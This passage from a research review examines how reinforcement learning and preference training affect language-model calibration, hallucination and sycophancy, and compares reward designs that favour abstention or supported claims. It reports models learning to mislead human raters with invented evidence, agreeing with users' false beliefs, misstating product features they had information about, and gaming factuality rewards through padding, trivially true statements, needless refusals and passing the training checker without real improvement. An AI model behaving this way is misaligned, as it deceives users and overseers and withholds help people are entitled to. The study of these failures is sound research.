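Rewarding only right answers also changes how a model spreads its probability. In the birthday example, the model gives March 67%, June 24% and October 9%. If these probabilities are well calibrated, the first choice is right on 67% of such questions, the second on 24% and the third on 9%. A model that samples in proportion to them is right about 51% of the time (0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09²), compared with 67% if it always picks its first choice. The reward therefore favours putting all the probability on March.

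That improves accuracy but makes the model's answers look more certain than they should. Ten samples would now always agree, which implies 100% confidence in answers that are right 67% of the time. Expected calibration error measures this gap by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the difference between each group's confidence and accuracy. Here it is 0.33.

In the best-known example, GPT-4's calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 in the pretrained model to 0.074 after further training, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report. The reward in that training came largely from human preferences, so the result doesn't directly test the effect of rewarding correct answers.

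Yao and colleagues measured calibration on TriviaQA by asking the model each question ten times. They took its confidence to be the share of samples that gave the most common answer. The values before training are calculated from their published differences, except for GLM.

| Model after training | Training | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.146 | 0.120 |
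| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation only | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation only | 0.110 | 0.183 |

After reinforcement learning, calibration got worse in three cases and better in one. Yao and colleagues also argue that the models whose calibration got worse lose their internal representation of uncertainty. Their evidence is a table of hidden-state probe results, but nine of its ten numbers are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies. That looks like a copying error, so the claim needs another test.

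Studies since 2025 have measured the narrowing more directly through entropy. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*. They report that basic reinforcement learning easily causes entropy to collapse, and that one study attributes the performance gains to this drop. Other studies find that fine-tuning widens the range of answers and reinforcement learning narrows it.

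One sign of narrowing is that the base model can match the trained model if it gets enough attempts. A model that solves a problem on 5% of tries has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64. Reinforcement learning may therefore raise the success rate on a single try without giving the model new abilities. But the survey also cites studies in which trained models found solutions that their base models did not, especially when fine-tuning had first taught them the basic skills.

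Falling entropy also counts against one of Li and Ng's proposed causes, that training forces a model to keep its outputs varied. Their argument may hold early in training or for methods designed to preserve variety, but it is a poor explanation for confident errors in a finished model.

### Does temperature matter less afterwards?

If training narrows the distribution, temperature should have less effect over its usual range. In the birthday example, reinforcement learning might triple the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 6, 3 and 0.

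| Temperature | Chance of March before training | Chance of March after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 67% | 95% |
| 2 | 51% | 79% |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 causes a 20-point drop before training but only a 5-point drop afterwards. After training, the user would need a temperature of 3 to restore the probabilities the model originally had at *T*=1. If March is wrong, the model will repeat the error almost every time, and methods that look for disagreement between samples will rarely detect it.

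A real reasoning model may not behave like this. It can write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a different token early on can lead to a different conclusion. Training may also narrow the range of answers to maths problems much more than to obscure factual questions, which it seldom includes.

A direct test would sample one open model at several temperatures before and after reinforcement learning, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the same factual questions. None of the training experiments described above reports this comparison. Li and Ng, for instance, sampled all their models at a temperature of 1. Roig's sweep covered many temperatures, but it compared finished models that differed in much more than reinforcement learning. The smaller effect of temperature is therefore a prediction based on falling entropy, and these experiments don't show whether it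 holds for hallucination.

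## How optimising for approval changes truthfulness

Developers need an answer key to reward correct answers, and requests for advice or a summary rarely have one. Developers therefore train models for these requests on people's preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

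When models are optimised for approval, truth affects the reward only if raters notice it, so a false answer that convinces them gets the same reward as a true one. Choosing models by accuracy encourages guessing, but unlike a preference rating, an accuracy score never gives credit for a false answer.

### From comparisons to a reward

Most reward models give each answer a score *r* and use the difference between two scores to predict which answer people will choose:

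- chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))

Suppose a model gives two answers to a question equally often, one confident but false and the other hesitant but true. Suppose also that raters without time to check the answers pick the false one 70% of the time. The reward model matches their choices by scoring the false answer 0.85 points higher, since ln(0.7/0.3) is about 0.85.

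Training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of such training, in which β is the optimisation pressure:

- new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β*r*)

| Pressure β | False answers, if 70% of raters prefer them | False answers, if 30% of raters prefer them |
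|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |

If a moderate majority of raters prefer one answer, optimising for their approval trains the model to give that answer almost every time. The same training removes almost all the false answers if most raters prefer the true one.

### Best-of-n selection and over-optimisation

The simplest way to apply this pressure is best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers. An answer that outscores a share *u* of the model's answers becomes *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to appear. With *n*=16, the very best answers become 16 times as likely, while an average-ranked one becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives the pressure:

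- pressure = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For *n*=16 this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or 1.84 nats.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the pressure rises. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. When the researchers selected answers by a smaller model's score, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. For best-of-n selection, this formula fitted the gold score well:

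- gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

*d* is the square root of the pressure, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). The table uses made-up values, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, and assumes the learned score rises by 1 for each unit of *d*.

| Answers compared | Pressure (nats) | Learned score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
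| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n*=1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n*=60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but at much higher pressures, so the same number of nats can mean different amounts of over-optimisation in the two methods.

Random error in the learned score explains only part of this. If the error varies as much as true quality does, about half of any gain in the learned score is real. Ordinary random error would therefore slow the improvement in true quality but not reverse it. True quality falls only if there are worse errors, such as the reward model greatly overrating some unusual answers.

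Training methods that skip the separate reward model are also prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that nearly the same formula fitted these methods as fitted those with a separate reward model.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%.

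In all three studies, a model scored overall quality, not truth. The studies show that a learned score can diverge from what it is meant to measure, but not that hallucination increases when it does.

### When people approve of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and a coding model of the same size to write programs. Both tasks had answer keys, so the researchers could compare approval with correctness.

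The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The coding model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. 35 paid readers and 10 students judged answers to 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

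| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training for approval hardly changed correctness. The reading-comprehension models invented evidence both before and after training, but people found the later evidence more convincing. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or contradicted the answer, whereas afterwards it could include authoritative-looking statistics. Wen and colleagues did not count how often the models invented evidence, so the study shows that errors became more persuasive but cannot show whether hallucinations became more frequent.

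The time limit probably enlarged the effect. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read, so the judges had to rely heavily on the model's argument. However, raters are often rushed in practice too.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for actually being correct, correctness improved and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose much less. The main cause therefore seems to be the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

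### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied messages that a judge could check against a source text. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

For each task, a model wrote two messages for each of 1,024 sources, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers chose between them. One training method, called selection here, fine-tuned the model on the message the majority chose. Keeping the preferred message of two applies weak optimisation pressure, about 0.19 nats, although fine-tuning on the chosen messages may change the model more than that. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

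GPT-4o then judged messages about another 1,024 sources per task. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Problem | Model | Before | Selection | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| "Disinformation" in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
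| "Disinformation" in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Populist language and encouragement of unsafe acts also increased in both models, but these are not hallucinations.

The paper's headline figures are relative increases, which look much larger than the absolute changes. It reports the rise in Qwen's posts from 1.66% to 4.79% as 188.6%, and the rise in its sales pitches from 0.91% to 1.43% as 57.1%. In a thousand messages, posts rose from about 17 to 49 and pitches from about 9 to 15. The six extra pitches could easily be due to chance, but the 32 extra posts almost certainly are not. The fall in Llama's posts, from about 80 to 57, is borderline.

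The abstract also pairs results from different experiments. It sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama trained by selection and the second from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, it combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. After selection, Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.1% of contests against the original model's pitches, so there was hardly any commercial gain to explain the extra misrepresentation.

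The judge checked for "disinformation" only by looking for numbers in a message that were not explicitly in the source. It could flag a post that gave 80 deaths in a bombing when the article reported at least 78. But it would miss an invented quotation, and might flag a total correctly calculated from the source's numbers. The sales check was broader and covered unfair or deceptive practices. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

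El and Zou compared the judge's labels with human labels on 20 examples for each check, and the labels matched on 18 for each of the three problems in the table. That sample is too small to estimate the judge's error rate accurately enough for problems this rare. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches, it would report about ten misrepresentations in 1,024 even if there were none, which is close to Qwen's starting rate. An error rate that stayed the same before and after training would not by itself create an increase.

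The simulated audience is a bigger limitation. GPT-4o-mini played every member from character descriptions, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. These simulated readers saw only the two messages, not the source, so they could not check for inventions and penalise them. Real readers sometimes know the facts or look them up. With a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar traits, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average.

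The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. In 520 of 925 choices (56%), participants preferred a trained Llama model's sales pitch to the original model's. But El and Zou did not test whether invented details caused this preference, and a livelier style could also have caused it.

### What decides the direction

Llama's posts are a counterexample. After training for approval with text feedback, they won 52.4% of contests against the original model's posts and contained unsupported numbers less often. El and Zou don't explain why, but the simulated readers may have preferred posts with fewer numbers.

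Shapira and colleagues prove that more optimisation pressure makes false answers more common if they are over-represented among the model's high-scoring answers, and rarer if true answers are. Under weak pressure, the direction depends on which group has the higher average score, but under strong pressure, a few false answers with exceptionally high scores can make false answers more common even when true ones score better on average. The effect is small if the starting model almost never gives the false answer, because the reward has little to amplify.

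They tested this on sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. The prompts were factual questions with additions such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

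This is good evidence that the same method can work in either direction, though the falsehood here comes from the user, not the model. It also shows why an overall average can mislead. The correction was preferred on most prompts, but the model was still more sycophantic after full preference training than before it.

Ratings depend on whether raters can check an answer, and may also depend on whether they asked the question. Shapira and colleagues suggest that when a prompt contains a mistake, the people who wrote it may reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they believe the mistake. The researchers haven't tested this. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained of flattery and uncritical agreement. The company blamed an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy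 in check.

### Ignorance and misstatements that pay

A model may invent an answer because it lacks the information, or it may misstate information it has because training rewarded the misstatement. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated these cases in *Machine Bullshit* by controlling what a shopping assistant could see. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to truth.

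In each of 3,600 scenarios, a user wants a feature such as 5G support, and the assistant has a table of product features that the user can't see. For the cheapest of three products, the table lists the feature as present, lists it as absent, or leaves it out. These are the shares of answers in which Llama 3 8B said that the product had the feature, before and after preference training aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

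| Feature in the assistant's table | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Left out | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the table left the feature out, a positive claim was a fabrication. But the same information was missing before and after training, so lack of information alone can't explain the increase. The model presented the feature as unknown in 62.3% of these cases before training and only 9.7% afterwards. When the table listed the feature as absent, the trained model still gave the wrong answer about two thirds of the time, even though the right one was in its prompt.

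Liang and colleagues also compared the model's claims with its internal estimates, taken from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two. Suppose the model gives four products probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 of having a feature. If it claims the feature for only the first two, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for the third, the correlation falls to 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42. A model that always stated the opposite of its estimate would also score 0, so the sign of the correlation matters. Preference training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's claims followed its estimates less closely after training, and not that it had become more confused about the facts.

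Unverified claims rose by 55.6% in the shopping scenarios but by only about 9.4% in a broader set covering 100 kinds of assistant. The exact percentages are uncertain because an OpenAI model, o3-mini, judged the claims, and human raters agreed with one another only slightly about which claims counted as unverified.

Some of the harm came from statements that were literally true. For example, an assistant might mention an investment fund's strong past returns but omit its high risk. Such misleading statements damaged the quality of people's purchases nearly twice as much after training as before, and became more harmful than unverified claims. A checker that looks up each claim separately would pass these misleading statements because they are literally true.

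A model that answers wrongly despite having the information it needs was not necessarily rewarded for the error. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. Llama's rate of false claims before training was 11.8%, and some of these may have been similar lapses. The rise to 67.9% on the same scenarios after training suggests that the reward was responsible for the increase, which a more complete product table would not have prevented.

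## Rewards for supported answers and for abstention

Rewarding only correct answers discourages abstention, and rewarding approval can make false answers more convincing. Since 2025, several research teams have kept the same kind of training, usually GRPO, and changed what the reward measures. Hallucination fell in most of their experiments, sometimes by more than half, so optimisation pressure can also reduce it. But some models learned to raise their scores without becoming more useful.

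Suppose a user asks when a small-town bridge opened, and the model's best guess has a 40% chance of being right. Under the usual reward, guessing earns 0.4 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. The newer rewards change this calculation in different ways.

### Ranking abstention above error

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind SAFE) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, a guess about the bridge earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so abstaining is better.

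Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to this question: two right, three wrong and three abstentions. With the three-way reward, the advantages are 1.44 for a right answer, 0.16 for an abstention and −1.12 for an error, so training makes abstention more likely instead of less. On a question the model usually gets right, the average reward is positive, so an abstention has a negative advantage and becomes less likely.

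Wei and colleagues trained several small models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward that treated abstentions as errors. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over all four sets.

| Training | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Right, from memory | Wrong, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
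| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| Accuracy only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 31.0% | 20.5% |

The last two rows differ only in the reward. Compared with training for accuracy alone, the three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half, but it produced 6 to 8 fewer right answers per hundred questions.

Changing the reward for abstaining changes how confident a model must be before guessing is the better choice, and the model's behaviour on CRAG changed accordingly. The share of right answers is calculated from the published scores.

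| Reward for abstaining | Guessing threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues prefer the middle row because it has the largest gap between right and wrong answers. That measure also scores an abstention as zero, so it already favours the middle row. A hospital might reasonably prefer the last row.

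### Scoring stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model answer every question and state its confidence, *q*, as a number from 0 to 1. Their method is called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

- reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a measure first proposed for weather forecasts. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as:

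- average reward = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

| Stated confidence in the bridge's date | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 40% | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.07 |
| 100% | −0.20 |

The second part of the formula is zero only when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right, so the reward is highest when the model states its confidence accurately. The remaining *p*² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the formula also rewards the model for choosing its best answer.

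The Brier score alone would not do this. A model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest guess about the bridge would lose 0.24 on average. Adding a point for a right answer makes the honest guess score higher. It would not do so under the logarithmic score, another common measure of confidence, because the honest guess would still average −0.27, compared with zero for the wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that adding the point works if the penalty for a bad confidence estimate has a limit. The logarithmic score has no such limit.

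In the RLCR experiments, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with accompanying paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer were removed. The table compares RLCR with the usual reward on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA, right | HotpotQA, calibration error | Other sets, right | Other sets, calibration error |
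|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. It hardly changed the number of wrong answers, because the model always answers, but its confidence scores better reflected how likely each answer was to be correct. An app could then hide answers below whatever confidence its users need, without retraining the model. Such a filter would still make many mistakes, since the confidence scores had an AUROC of only 0.69 on HotpotQA.

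### Checking claims against evidence

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewards facts in the model's reasoning. A right final answer earns 2. Any other answer, including "I don't know", earns −1 plus a fifteenth of a point for each claim in the reasoning that Wikipedia supports. This bonus is capped at one point. If the reasoning about the bridge contains six supported claims, a guess earns 0.44 on average and "I don't know" earns −0.6. Ren and colleagues want the reward to teach models the limits of their knowledge, but like FSPO's, it favours guessing.

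They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models on about 1,800 answers from DeepSeek-R1, then trained them with this reward on about 3,200 questions. The effects were small and mixed. On SimpleQA, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 1.9% to 4.6% for one model and fell from 5.2% to 4.6% for the other. On a Chinese version of the test, both gained about 3 points. Fine-tuning probably accounts for much of the change. With the same fine-tuning but a reward only for correct formatting, the first model scored 3.7% on SimpleQA and did slightly better on the Chinese test than with the full reward.

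Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, applied claim-level scoring to long answers. If a web search supports *F* of an answer's *T* claims, then:

- reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × *w*

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. In the third, *w* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and preference, respectively.

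If the score is precision alone, meaning the share of claims that have support, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the current score. Suppose a model is writing a history of the town and could add the bridge's date. If 9 of the other 10 claims have support, the current score is 90%, and the model should add the date only if it is more than 90% likely to be supported. If only 3 of the 10 have support, the threshold falls to 30%.

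Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,000 synthetic questions, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. Across six benchmarks, the share of claims that were supported rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. Supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, and unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 54.4% of the time. A model trained on a fixed set of answer pairs reached nearly the same share of supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

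### All-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward called binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). A response earns 1 if a judge finds nothing in it that contradicts retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. An abstention therefore earns 1. The reward alone would favour abstaining whenever the model had any doubt, but a penalty for moving far from the starting model limits this.

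They trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Out of every 100 questions, right answers fell from about 20 to 18 and wrong answers from 71 to 27, while the trained model declined to answer 55. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained models on short and long answers together. A correct short answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and a refusal 0.1. A long answer earned 1 only if a judge found support for every claim, minus penalties for bad formatting and thin content. The table compares the short-answer rewards on the bridge question.

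| Reward | Average for guessing | Abstaining | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | −0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 0.44 | −0.6 | 0% |
| Binary RAR, without its penalty | 0.4 | 1 | never |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.4 | 0.1 | 10% |

The 10% threshold fits the results for Qwen3-4B. On SimpleQA, only about 4% of the model's attempts were right before training, so refusing usually earned a higher reward. Training cut wrong answers from 70.6% to 13.0% of questions, and right answers from 2.7% to 1.8%. On TriviaQA, about a third of its attempts were right before training. Wrong answers then fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, and right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%.

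This caution depended on the prompt. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions. They advise developers to include it in the prompt that precedes every chat, although other software built on the same model might not include it.

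### Paying for good writing only when it is faithful

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) combines a reward for faithfulness with one for writing quality. A checker marks any unsupported passages in an answer. If it marks none, the answer scores 1 plus a reward for good writing. Otherwise the score is minus the fraction of the text that was marked, and good writing adds nothing. A well-written summary with 5% of its text marked therefore scores −0.05.

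The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, including versions trained on a single reward and on the plain average of the two.

| Reward | Summaries flagged as hallucinated | Creative-writing score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3% | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.7% | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing only | 24.3% | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of the two | 3.7% | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 27.5 | 12.4 |

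Optimising for writing alone more than tripled the hallucination rate, while optimising for faithfulness alone made the writing worse. HARPO improved both, though this may not be due entirely to withholding the writing reward, because HARPO also starts with mostly creative tasks and gradually replaces them with factual ones. With a fixed mix of tasks, its hallucination rate was 4.1%, slightly higher than with the plain average. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

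### How models game factuality rewards

An answer can contain fewer errors because the model has removed its doubtful claims, or because it has stopped addressing the question. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model asked about Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney, acknowledged that it lacked details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both precision and detail.

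Their comparison of rewards shows how a score can improve while answers get worse.

| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
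| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The third row has the best precision but the least useful answers, because the model padded them with general facts. Adding the preference term solved most of this problem, but the padding returned when detail was given a high weight. The main results come from the fourth row, which does not reward detail.

When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded the share of supported claims, the model produced similar padding, along with vague statements that were trivially true. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 for binary RAR. An all-or-nothing reward gives no extra credit for padding, but it favours very short answers. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, answers became too short to be useful, but tripling the penalty prevented this. The researchers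 also stopped training if any measure of general ability fell by more than 10%, which partly explains the good results on those measures.

Wang and colleagues had less success preventing short answers. Even with a penalty for thin content, Qwen3-4B's biographies shrank from 16.6 claims to 8.0, while the share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 75.7%. When they replaced this penalty with a reward for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, the number of claims hardly rose. Directly rewarding the number of claims produced longer answers with more errors. The share of biographies without an error rose from 5% to 44%, but some of this improvement came from refusals. The model refused about 30% of the requests, and a refusal with no claims counted as error-free.

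Too much abstention can also come from a poor checker. When Wei and colleagues replaced TruthRL's judge model with a simple rule, hallucination fell to 3.6%, but the model gave almost no right answers and abstained on nearly everything else. This may be because a rule that rejects correct answers for their wording makes answering look riskier than it is. Another method, R-Tuning, fine-tunes a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it never got right in 256 tries. A Llama model trained this way on CRAG declined 91% of school maths problems, while the TruthRL version declined 3% and solved slightly more than before training.

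### Rewarding citations that exist

A small student project at Stanford used a reward that is harder to fool. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to cite real papers when answering medical questions. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases. In a test on 47 references, it accepted no false ones and rejected about 8% of the real ones. The reward was:

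- reward = (real references − 2 × invented references) / all references − a small penalty for uncited sentences

An answer with no references earned a reward of −1. Goyal trained the model on questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each.

| Training step | Invented references | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.5% | −1.56 |
| 750 | 76.7% | −1.31 |
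| 1,000 | 79.2% | −1.36 |
| 1,479 (continued from step 750) | 79.7% | −1.41 |

Results worsened after step 750. The same program supplied the reward and measured the results, and its score on the test questions fell. When a learned reward model is over-optimised, by contrast, the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. Goyal suspects that the language model had drifted too far from its starting point, though it may also have adapted too closely to the COVID-19 questions.

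The decline is small enough to be due to chance. Goyal also picked step 750 because it scored best on the same 40 questions, which makes a later drop more likely. A smaller model peaked at the same step, which is some evidence that the decline is real. Ren and colleagues also report that factual accuracy generally peaked around 150 steps. Most of the later drops were about one point, though, and one model's SimpleQA score kept rising.

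The trained model could also have raised its reward by citing nothing, which scored −1, compared with its average of −1.31. Citing references scored better than citing none only if more than about a third of them were real. The model still cited about seven or eight references per answer, perhaps because it so rarely cited none that training had little chance to reinforce doing so. On one specialised question, however, it drifted towards famous papers on other subjects, since the reward checked only that a paper existed.

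### Why the judge must be separate

Training rewards any answer that the judge passes, including a false one. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers contain a hallucination, and the judge catches 12. Training then replaces 6 of those 12 hallucinations with ones the judge misses, and removes the other 6. The rate measured by the judge falls from 12% to 0%, while the true rate falls only from 20% to 14%. A second judge that misses different errors could detect some of the remaining 14.

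The checker that supplied HARPO's reward also judged its results, a problem Yu and colleagues warn readers about. On human-labelled summaries, the checker caught only 61% of the hallucinated ones. The fall in HARPO's measured hallucination rate from 7.3% to 1.1% is therefore good evidence that the model learned to pass the checker, but weaker evidence about its true hallucination rate.

Other teams separated the training judge from the evaluation judge to varying degrees. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a Qwen model as the judge in training and GPT-4.1 models to measure hallucination. Wei and colleagues had three judge models score TruthRL's answers on CRAG, and the measured hallucination rate varied only from 18.2% to 20.2%. Wang and colleagues used the same judge for training and for FACTS Grounding, but switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search for biographies and other long answers written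 without a source document. This makes their results on those answers more convincing than those on FACTS Grounding.

Training and evaluation can share weaknesses even when they use different judge models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for the two, but both sets of models split answers into claims and searched Google for evidence. A false claim repeated on many websites could pass both. Human checks would help, but the researchers did none because of the cost, which they estimated at about $4 per answer. Even a separate judge loses some of its independence if developers use its scores to decide when to stop training or which version to keep.
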